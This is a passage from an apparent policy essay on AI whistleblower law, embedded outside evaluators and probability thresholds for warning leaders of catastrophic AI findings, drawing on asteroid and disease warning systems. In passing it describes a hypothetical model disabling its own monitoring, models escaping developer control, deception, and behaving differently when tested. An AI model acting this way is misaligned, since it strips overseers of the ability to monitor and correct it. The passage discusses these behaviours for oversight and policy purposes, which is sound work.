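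The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should try it first. They did not ask for a route to a president or prime minister.

Companies and legislators have since met some of these demands. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had voided its non-disparagement clauses, according to TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken the law.

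### Whom California protects

The whistleblower section of SB 53, which FindLaw reproduces, bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for reporting a qualifying danger, or from using a contract, such as a confidentiality agreement, to prevent the report. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

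The testers in the example would almost certainly qualify, but a product engineer who happened to notice the model switching off its own monitoring might not. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, concludes that the definition could cover anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risk, and that a court may have to decide. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have protected any employee. The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluation firms, although companies often hire them to look for dangerous behavior.

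California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but only if they report a violation of the law. In the hypothetical case, it could still protect any employee who reported the company with reasonable cause to believe it had broken SB 53, either by leaving the estimate out of its regular summary to the state or by publicly describing the model as safe. The tester may have a stronger case reporting the omission than the danger, because it is much easier to prove that the estimate was left out than that it was correct.

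A covered employee who loses their job must first show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief before the case ends, and it must consider whether the dismissal would deter other employees from reporting. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, one hundredth of the maximum for other breaches of SB 53. A lawsuit for damages is probably the larger threat to a company.

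Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person who made a report every month, and must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone accused in a report. The tester could use this channel to reach the board without going through the chief executive, though the directors might not see the report for three months.

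Reports may not stay anonymous. LawAI notes that nothing expressly stops a company from trying to identify the person who filed a report, and in the example only three testers and a manager may know about the finding. Employees need only act in good faith to use the channel, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause, which is a higher standard. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly, be identified and fired for it, and have no claim under this section.

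### Whether 1 in 1,000 is a "specific and substantial danger"

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. Reasonable cause is probably the easiest requirement to meet. The tester may turn out to be wrong, as long as the evidence justified the belief at the time. Test records and a written calculation should normally be enough, even if colleagues interpret them differently.

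The danger is probably specific if the tests identify the model and show how it could cause harm. But SB 53 recognizes only three ways for a model to cause a catastrophe: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. If the tests showed that criminals could direct the model to shut down hospitals, the tester would have no protection for reporting that danger, however likely it was.

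It is much less clear whether the danger is substantial. Here too the statute sets no minimum probability, so a company could argue that 1 in 1,000 is too small. The tester could answer that severity also counts. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 51 deaths, just over California's threshold, amounts to an average of about 0.05 deaths, while the same chance of a million deaths amounts to an average of 1,000. A court that multiplied probability by harm could easily dismiss the first danger but would find it hard to call the second insubstantial.

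A tester who believes the true figure is 1 in 50 has a better claim to protection than one who accepts 1 in 1,000, although both are looking at the same evidence. LawAI warns that "catastrophic risk" is so hard to calculate that the requirement may discourage reporting. A careful lawyer could tell the tester that the claim was reasonable but could not promise that it would win.

### Whether a letter to the president counts

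Under SB 53, covered employees can report a danger to the state attorney general, "a federal authority", a supervisor or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The president leads the federal executive branch, so a letter to the president goes to a federal authority in the ordinary sense of the term. But SB 53 doesn't define the term, and LawAI notes that it may not include members of Congress. A court could read it to mean only an agency responsible for dealing with the danger.

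A letter to the president reporting a violation of the law is less clearly protected. The general California statute protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency", and the US Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the federal law on administrative procedure. California courts wouldn't have to follow that reading in an employment case, but a company's lawyers would cite it.

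The safest course is to send the full report to the attorney general or a federal agency and ask them to pass it on. Sending a copy to the White House might bring it to the president sooner, but if a court decided the president was not a protected recipient, the company could cite the copy as a legitimate reason for dismissing the tester. SB 53 does not name California's governor as a recipient either. The attorney general can forward reports to the governor, but the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that the state must weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before it shares incident reports this way.

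SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect someone who goes to the public, even when danger is imminent, and its list of recipients for disclosures doesn't include independent safety organizations. These limits became relevant in October 2026, when news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company alleged that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three researchers had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

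In an open letter, the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". They also accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. But if an employee did send a finding to an outside safety group, one of the routes the 2024 signers had asked for, SB 53's protection for reports of danger would not clearly apply.

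### European protection and the federal bill

People whose contracts fall under EU law were due to gain enforceable protection in August 2026, when the EU's Whistleblower Directive was to start covering breaches of the AI Act. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, also point to an online tool for sending reports to the AI Office. The directive also protects contractors, relatives who might suffer retaliation, and people who go public when there is a risk of irreversible damage. But it covers only breaches of EU law, so a tester would have to connect the finding to one, such as the developer's failure to update its risk report.

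Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have made a broader promise not to retaliate against "any person" who gives competent authorities information about systemic risks learned through work for the company, if that person has reasonable grounds to think it true. The promise does not require that anyone broke the law or that the risk meet a minimum probability. An American contractor with the hypothetical finding might therefore have more protection when writing to Brussels than to Sacramento. However, the promise gives the contractor no obvious right to sue, and "competent authorities" most naturally means regulators rather than heads of government.

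The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who tell federal agencies or Congress about a violation of federal law, or about a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Anyone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later sue, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. The bill has no 50-death threshold, but the word "substantial" would cause the same problem as in California. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

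| Rule | Who can use it | What they can report | Is a letter to a head of government protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Arguably, for the president; the governor is not named |
| California's general law | Any employee | A violation of the law | Uncertain |
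| EU directive | Workers and contractors | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | Not a normal reporting route |
| EU Code of Practice | Anyone who works for a signatory | Information about systemic risks | Only if the leader counts as a competent authority |
| Federal bill | Employees and contractors | A violation of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | The president is not a named recipient |

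### Trade secrets and classified information

A useful warning may have to include trade secrets, such as how the company trained the model. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. If the company has broken no law by running the model, the immunity may not apply. The tester could describe the danger without the technical details, but officials would then have less information to check the estimate.

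Classified information makes the problem harder, and the classified tests of AI models that the White House ordered in June 2026 make such cases more likely. An employee with a security clearance who learned of a finding through those tests could commit a crime by sending it to California's attorney general, whose staff may not have clearances. The president is allowed to see any classified document, but the people who open the president's mail are not. Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who can bring it to the head of the agency and to the intelligence committees in Congress. Whether an AI company's engineer counts as such a contractor would depend on how the government arranged the tests.

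SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A tester who thought the military's lawful use of a model was dangerous would therefore have no protection under California's catastrophic-risk provision, and might be unable to describe that use to anyone outside the classified system.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Outside evaluators could notice the same evidence as the testers, and their careers would not depend on the company. Until recently, they often saw only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could do serious damage while employees use it internally. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in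 development.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it will let outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. The METR team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Sizov (2026) writes in a Ukrainian news report that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

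Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. Those examiners work for the government and can bring a problem straight to a regulator, but METR is a private nonprofit. The terms Sizov describes concern publication, so a government would normally learn of METR's conclusions when everyone else did.

METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. METR (2026) found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that one kind of catastrophic risk was very low. The reviewers had seen a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of its risk report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. A president's advisers could have read the review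 but not the five passages.

In October 2026 METR published a redacted report on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and science committee, asked for the unredacted version. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's UK office, refused on December 4, saying the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. The refusal shows that a company may withhold an evaluator's evidence from elected officials even when it calls the findings serious. Because the committee belongs to the legislature, the refusal doesn't show what Anthropic would tell a prime minister.

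On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but reached the same conclusion about their access.

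Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control, including during internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI denied the team access to something important, readers could at least learn of the gap.

The published terms are most detailed for Transluce, a nonprofit that will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will see at least one model that only OpenAI uses, along with the step-by-step reasoning models write before answering. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce controls the rest of the report, but it may not publish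 results about internal-only models. It could therefore discover the danger in the hypothetical case and be unable to tell the public.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the nonprofit foundation that oversees OpenAI. The committee can halt a model's release, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had used its power to delay releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. But Transluce's published terms don't provide for warning a government. If the committee dismissed the finding, Transluce's staff would need to rely on other law or their contract for protection, because SB 53's whistleblower section does not cover evaluation firms.

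### Leaks, false alarms and partial knowledge

Companies most readily object that a protected route will become a source of leaks. A report may reveal methods of attack or a training method that a foreign rival would like to copy. The 2024 signers partly accepted this objection by agreeing that staff should protect trade secrets and first use an adequate confidential process. A short list of government recipients also limits the danger. But those recipients must be able to keep secrets, and LawAI notes that California's external channels do not guarantee confidentiality for the person reporting.

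False alarms are a more serious problem because a single mistaken person can cause one. If 20 employees see an ambiguous but harmless result, and each has an independent 5% chance of mistaking it for a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. This is the unilateralist's curse again, except that the most worried person acts instead of the most optimistic one. An agency could reduce the damage by asking the other 19 for their views before alerting anyone higher up. A letter sent directly to a president gets no such check unless the president's staff do it themselves.

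The tester may also not know what the company has already done, such as restricting the model or warning the NSA. LawAI points out that a protected route gives a company a reason to tell staff when it has reported an incident, so that nobody reports it again unnecessarily. But managers could instead show worrying results to fewer people, which would reduce both mistaken and correct reports. And if the company had warned the government through a classified channel, it might not be allowed to tell the tester, who would then go to the attorney general honestly believing that nobody in government knew.

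## How likely a catastrophe must be before a leader is told

A tester, an outside evaluator and a chief executive can all bring a finding to the government, but none of the AI laws specifies how probable a catastrophe must be before a president is told. Cost-benefit reasoning gives a simple formula for that threshold. Governments have also written thresholds for asteroids and epidemics, where they have long had to decide when to pass on uncertain warnings.

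### Weighing a warning against its cost

Let p be the probability of the catastrophe and L the loss if it happens, so that the expected loss is p × L. Telling the leader helps only if the leader then does something to reduce that loss. Let r be the share of the expected loss that the leader's action would remove, and C the cost of the warning, including officials' time, delays to the model and any public alarm if the news leaks. The warning is worth giving when

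p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the notification threshold:

p > C / (r × L)

Suppose the warning costs $50 million, the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and the leader's action would remove 1% of the expected loss. Then r × L is $100 billion, and the threshold is 1 in 2,000. The invented finding, at 1 in 1,000, is above the threshold, and the expected benefit of the warning is $100 million, twice its cost.

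Suppose that repeated false alarms have made the leader's staff skeptical, so that r is only 0.1%. The threshold rises to 1 in 200 and the expected benefit falls to $10 million. The developer should therefore not take the finding to the leader, even though the evidence about the model has not changed.

| Loss if the catastrophe happens | Threshold if the leader removes 1% of the expected loss | Threshold if the leader removes 0.1% |
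|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The essay *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the worse an outcome is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The rows of this table follow that relation. The columns matter just as much, because a leader who can do nothing about a danger gains little from hearing of it, however terrible it is.

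For direct notification, r should include only what the leader adds. Suppose an agency that already has the finding could remove 0.9% of the expected loss, and the leader could raise that to 1%. The r for telling the leader is then 0.1%. The case for telling the agency would be strong, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe would not justify also telling the leader. If the agency has no power to restrict the model, however, nearly all of the benefit depends on the leader.

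The formula gives absurd results if r, the share of the loss a leader would prevent, stays fixed. If r is 1%, telling a leader about a disaster at California's threshold of $1 billion in damage would save only $10 million, so under the formula a developer would not report even a certain disaster. A leader who knew a disaster was certain would prevent far more than 1% of the loss, so someone has to estimate r separately for each finding.

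The cost of a warning, C, also includes any damage it does to later warnings. If r fell from 1% to 0.1%, the loss would be $90 million for every later finding like the invented one. If one warning had a 1% chance of causing that fall, and 50 such findings were still to come, the expected loss would be $45 million. This would raise C from $50 million to $95 million, and the invented finding would only just qualify for a warning.

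Nobody knows these quantities precisely. If r and L could each be three times higher or lower than assumed, the threshold could be anywhere between about 1 in 220 and 1 in 18,000. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what people disagree about than for setting an exact threshold. Two officials who accept the same test result may still disagree about whether to tell the president, because one thinks the president would act and the other doesn't.

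### When the calculation may be wrong

A developer that calculates a probability far below any of these thresholds may still need to tell someone, because its argument could be flawed. That possibility matters even more for such a tiny figure than it did for the invented finding. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

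There is evidence that 1 in 1,000 is an optimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw. One statistical model estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give patients the wrong dose of a drug in about 1% to 2% of cases, although the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it.

A safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven, on Long Island, put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found that the study had wrongly treated Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. Their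 corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year, which shows that a safety argument can be flawed without the danger being real.

Suppose an AI developer calculates the risk of catastrophe as one in a million, and the threshold for telling a leader is 1 in 2,000. If there is a 5% chance that the developer's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk reaches the threshold.

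*Probing the Improbable* separates errors of calculation, model and theory. In AI testing, a calculation error might be a bug in the program that scores the tests. A model error might be a test that leaves out a tool employees give the system every day. Physicists made a model error in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. They left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A theoretical error might be the belief that an AI system behaves the same way whether or not it can tell it is being tested.

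A second, independent argument reduces the problem. With a 10% chance of flawed reasoning, the overall probability in the invented finding was about 1 in 345. If another team reached the same estimate by a different method, also with a 10% chance of error, both would be wrong 1% of the time and the overall probability would fall to about 1 in 840. But AI companies use similar tests and hire from the same small group of people, so two teams could easily share a mistake.

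### Whether any imagined disaster would qualify

A low threshold might oblige developers to report anything someone could imagine. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, roughly the value that US agencies use, human extinction would cost about $80 quadrillion. If a warning cost $50 million and the leader could remove 1% of the expected loss, the threshold would be a probability of 1 in 16 million. Almost no one could prove that an imagined scenario was less likely than that, especially since the proof itself could contain an error.

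Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg considered a version of this objection, that their argument would forbid dropping a pencil because nobody can completely rule out that doing so would destroy the world. They replied that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two expected losses cancel out. This reply works for pencils but less well for AI, because a clever person can describe a plausible way for many ordinary abilities to lead to disaster, which makes running the model look more dangerous than switching it off.

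The formula is part of a better reply. If a scenario includes no specific model, weakness or route to harm, a president has nothing to restrict or repair, so r is close to zero. The rest of the reply is a minimum standard of evidence, which someone applies before using the formula. In *Potentially Hazardous Asteroid Workshop*, a presentation on US policy, Lindley Johnson (2012) explained that NASA starts its notification procedures only after observations and analysis have shown that an object is a credible threat.

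For AI, the standard could be a test result that a second team has reproduced, together with a specific account of how the model could cause harm. The hypothetical finding includes a test result but might not meet this standard until someone repeats the runs. By the testers' estimate, the chance of a catastrophe during a two-week check would be about 1 in 26,000. That risk may be worth taking to avoid alarming the president over what turns out to be a software fault. Specialists at an agency could hear about the finding in the meantime, because a false alarm would do them much less harm.

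### The 1% threshold for asteroids

Space agencies have agreed on numerical thresholds for asteroids. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, must issue a warning when the chance of an impact exceeds 1% and the object is more than 10 meters across. The National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021) lists this threshold and those for more expensive steps.

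| Step | Probability of impact | Size | Expected date of impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| International warning | Above 1% | Over 10 meters | No limit |
| Planning for people on the ground | Above 10% | Over 20 meters | Within 20 years |
| Planning a space mission | Above 1% | Over 50 meters | Within 50 years |
| US mission to deflect or break up the object | Above 10% | Depends on likely harm to the United States | Within 50 years |

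The American criteria for a deflection mission resemble the formula. The impact must be likely to kill about 100 or more people in the United States, or to cost the country more than preventing it would. The mission must also be feasible and substantially more likely to reduce the chance of an impact than to increase it. Waiting for better data must substantially reduce the chance of success. AI rules rarely include this last condition, although it would help when another month of tests might settle a finding.

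The international warning threshold is cruder, because it is 1% for every object above the minimum size. In 2013, a 20-meter asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and did about $33 million in damage. A 1% chance of a similar event represents an expected loss of $330,000, which might justify an email to emergency managers but would hardly justify briefing a president. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a kilometer-wide asteroid hitting Earth would fall below the threshold, although the impact could devastate much of the world. In practice, astronomers publish their impact probabilities online, so governments could learn of such an object without a formal warning.

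American rules are much more specific about notifying agencies than about notifying the president. A 2008 law directed the White House science office to develop a policy for notifying "Federal agencies and relevant emergency response institutions", according to PolicyRisk's *Developing Policy and Recommending Responsible Federal Agency*, a copy of the provision. Under the resulting policy, NASA would notify the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), and the State Department would notify other countries (SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Specifies Agency Responsibilities for NEO Threats*, a summary of the letters to Congress).

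Under the 2021 protocols, NASA's administrator first notifies named contacts at the White House's National Security Council and science office, then military commands, the State Department and, if the impact could affect US territory, the Department of Homeland Security. NASA does not need White House approval to warn other agencies. The president later receives recommendations about space missions. The protocols describe no separate step for telling the president that an asteroid may be coming, so this presumably depends on the national security adviser.

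The National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023) told agencies to keep improving their procedures for notifying the White House and Congress, and to test them in exercises. Even in this system, perhaps the clearest for reporting a low-probability catastrophe, the written duty is to tell the executive branch.

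### A false alarm in 2004

On January 13, 2004, before these rules existed, a group of astronomers saw a prediction that an object later named 2004 AS1 was heading for Earth. Scientists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculated a one-in-four chance that it would hit the Northern Hemisphere within 36 hours, and no one was sure how or when to warn the authorities, according to the University Times. President Bush was about to give a speech on space policy at NASA headquarters.

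The estimate depended on four images that an automated telescope had taken over about an hour, according to the astronomer's page *2004 AS1 (When initial predictions go wrong...)*. That night an amateur astronomer photographed, through a gap in the clouds, the patch of sky where the object would have been if it were going to hit, and the patch was empty. The asteroid passed about 12 million kilometers away, 32 times as far as the Moon, and turned out to be ten times larger than astronomers had first thought, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid That Almost Hit*.

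Accounts differ on how close the astronomers came to calling the president. David Whitehouse's BBC report *Earth almost put on impact alert* (2004) states that researchers considered it. Clark Chapman, an astronomer involved in that night's discussions, told the San Francisco Chronicle that he had never considered phoning the White House directly (Hall, 2004, *The day the Earth was not threatened by an asteroid*). But he said he would have raised the alarm if clouds had prevented any more observations.

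A critic told the BBC that four observations were too few to give a sensible orbit, and that another hour or two would obviously have settled the matter. The critic was right about the evidence. A 25% probability would pass almost any threshold, but this estimate came from a calculation that was probably wrong, and allowing for that should have made it much lower. *Probing the Improbable* notes that doubt about an argument raises a very low estimate and lowers a very high one.

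Chapman's position was also reasonable, because waiting through a cloudy night could have used up most of the 36 hours available, even though waiting an hour used up little. An account on SpaceRef described the quick resolution as a success, but one that depended on unofficial and often unpaid cooperation.

In March 1998, astronomers issued a mistaken public warning about the asteroid 1997 XF11. Chapman concluded that there had been no basis for the announcement (Southwest Research Institute, 1998). The public heard that new data had removed the danger, but the original calculation should never have suggested one.

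### The 2025 warning about 2024 YR4

The formal system had its first real use in January 2025. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile had discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27. It was about 60 meters across, large enough to devastate a city. The first calculations gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and the estimate then rose for weeks.

*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, gives a chronology of the warnings. On January 27, three centers in the United States and Europe, each using its own method, agreed that the probability of impact had passed 1%. NASA notified the White House science office, FEMA, the Space Force and the State Department the following evening, when the estimate was 1.2%. The International Asteroid Warning Network told the United Nations on January 29, and the UN passed the warning to its member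 states a day later. The American estimate peaked at 3.1% on February 18, was below 1% two days later, and was 0.004% when NASA sent a final notice on February 24.

When an asteroid is going to miss Earth, its estimated chance of impact normally rises and then suddenly falls. If astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross a line 100 times as long as Earth is wide, with Earth somewhere on it, the chance of a hit is about 1%. If better data shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. It drops to zero once Earth is no longer on the line. In mid-January, Davide Farnocchia, an orbit specialist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimated a 70% chance that the impact probability would pass the 1% threshold. Officials could therefore prepare for a notice that would probably be a false alarm.

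President Trump, who had taken office eight days earlier, isn't on Borzych's list of people who received the first notice, although White House staff on the list could have passed it on to him. The change of administration made it slightly harder for NASA to find the right contacts. The protocols already called for a yearly check of the contact list, and this case suggests officials should also check it after every inauguration. NASA's science chief said the exercise had "wrung out some of the kinks" in the process, according to The Space Review.

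Alerting at the 1% threshold was too late for some specialists. Radar could have measured the asteroid's path very precisely, but only for a few days after its discovery, and the radar team didn't know that the asteroid mattered. Borzych says the difficulty is alerting people early without raising too many false alarms. In April 2025, NASA tried sending an automatic alert about another asteroid to its own planetary defense staff at a much lower level of risk. Specialists who can reduce the uncertainty may need to be told well before anyone has to act on it.

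### Four questions about disease

The International Health Regulations, which bind most of the world's countries, use no probability at all. Annex 2 is a decision instrument for officials who have to judge whether to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of an event. A single case of polio caused by the wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza requires a notice, just as smallpox does. For most other events, officials answer four questions:

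- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. The instrument also covers events of unknown origin, since officials may not know what is causing an illness. A country without enough information to answer the questions may consult WHO confidentially instead. A national contact office sends the notice, and the regulations let each country decide when to tell its president or prime minister.

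Words like "serious" and "unexpected" leave room for disagreement. In *Should This Event Be Notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein and colleagues asked national contact offices to apply the instrument to ten fictitious events. About four in five offices agreed with an expert panel on the events the panel thought required a notice. On the others, only about half agreed, and the rest would have sent an unnecessary notice. Erring toward notification makes sense for a specialist organization that can quickly discard a weak report, but it would waste time in a president's office.

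### What carries over to AI

The 1% figure used for asteroids does not carry over to AI. Astronomers share a theory of gravity and a well-tested way of turning observations into probabilities, and new observations usually bring their estimates together. AI researchers have no agreed method for turning test results into a probability of catastrophe, so more tests might not settle the disagreement among the testers in the invented case. An AI model may also behave differently when it is being watched, which an asteroid cannot do. Astronomers usually know when an asteroid would arrive long before they can be sure it will hit. A dangerous AI model has no such date, so nobody can calculate how long it is safe to wait.

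AI developers could easily copy NASA's asteroid notice. Its template has spaces for the probability of an impact, the reliability of the information, the remaining uncertainties, the next chance to reduce them, and whether anyone can prevent the impact. A developer could send the same information about a model, giving each tester's estimate instead of an average. NASA also sends a closing notice when a danger disappears, and a similar notice from developers would help officials learn how earlier AI warnings turned out.

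Estimates would be harder to check independently for AI findings than for asteroids. Three centers calculated the risk from the asteroid 2024 YR4 using data that any astronomer could see. The evidence for an AI finding normally belongs to one company, so a second estimate would depend on the access that the company gave outside evaluators.

The disease questions suit a field without a probability model. An AI version might ask whether the harm could be very large, whether the behavior was unexpected, whether the danger could spread before anyone stopped it, and whether the damage would be irreversible. For the invented finding, the answer to at least two of these would probably be yes, so the developer would have to notify an agency even if the testers never agreed on a probability. A great many other findings would probably qualify too, judging by Haustein's results. The agency could then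 use the cost-benefit formula, with a range of probabilities, to decide which ones to take to the president.

### What false alarms do to later warnings

The worked example assumed that false alarms could cut the value of telling a leader by nine tenths. The best-known evidence for a large effect comes from tornado warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, controlling for other influences on casualties. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a fairly typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

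Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to the sirens, so the explanation that residents had stopped listening is an inference. The survey evidence for it is mixed. Ripberger and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that those with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. Missed tornadoes also made the system seem inaccurate, so a forecaster can't protect its reputation just by issuing fewer warnings.

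Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such effect in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a survey of more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents took protective action, and residents generally believed that warnings were more accurate than they were. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, also found that people's impressions of the false alarm rate had little to do with the real one, but that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to respond.

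The disagreement may partly reflect what each team measured. Death counts are more reliable than people's memories of what they did, but they depend on many things besides trust. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms can do some harm, but probably much less than the worked example assumed. With the example's other numbers, the 1 in 1,000 finding stays above the threshold until r falls below 0.5%, half its original value. A 30% loss would raise the threshold only from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,400.

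This offers little reassurance about presidents, because the studies concern households that hear a siren and have a few minutes to reach a basement. A president's advisers may remember who was wrong last time, and may have their own reasons to mention it. False alarms would also be more common. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false, whereas 999 out of 1,000 correctly estimated findings like the hypothetical one would come to nothing.

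Whether those 999 count as false alarms may depend on how the developer words them. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible freeze. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly affect whether they followed the advice, but giving them the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions. If no catastrophe follows, a developer that reported a 1 in 1,000 chance has not made a mistake, as it probably would have by announcing that one was coming.

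## Whether warnings reach leaders through ordinary channels

How a developer words a probability matters only if the warning reaches the head of government. Supporters of agency reporting expect specialists to pass serious warnings upward, while supporters of direct notification expect officials to hold some back. Historians and official inquiries have traced several warnings, the oldest about the end of all life on Earth, closely enough to test these expectations.

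### The fear that a bomb would ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley to judge whether an atomic bomb was possible. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release more energy, and if that heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction could spread around the planet.

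Oppenheimer told his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton, that an atomic bomb might explode the air or the sea. Compton later described a private talk beside a lake in Michigan. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the talk to July 1943, but the physicists who were at Berkeley place the episode in 1942. In his 1956 memoir, quoted in CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025), Compton recalled deciding that the bombs must never be made without "a firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not cause such an explosion, but he named no acceptable probability.

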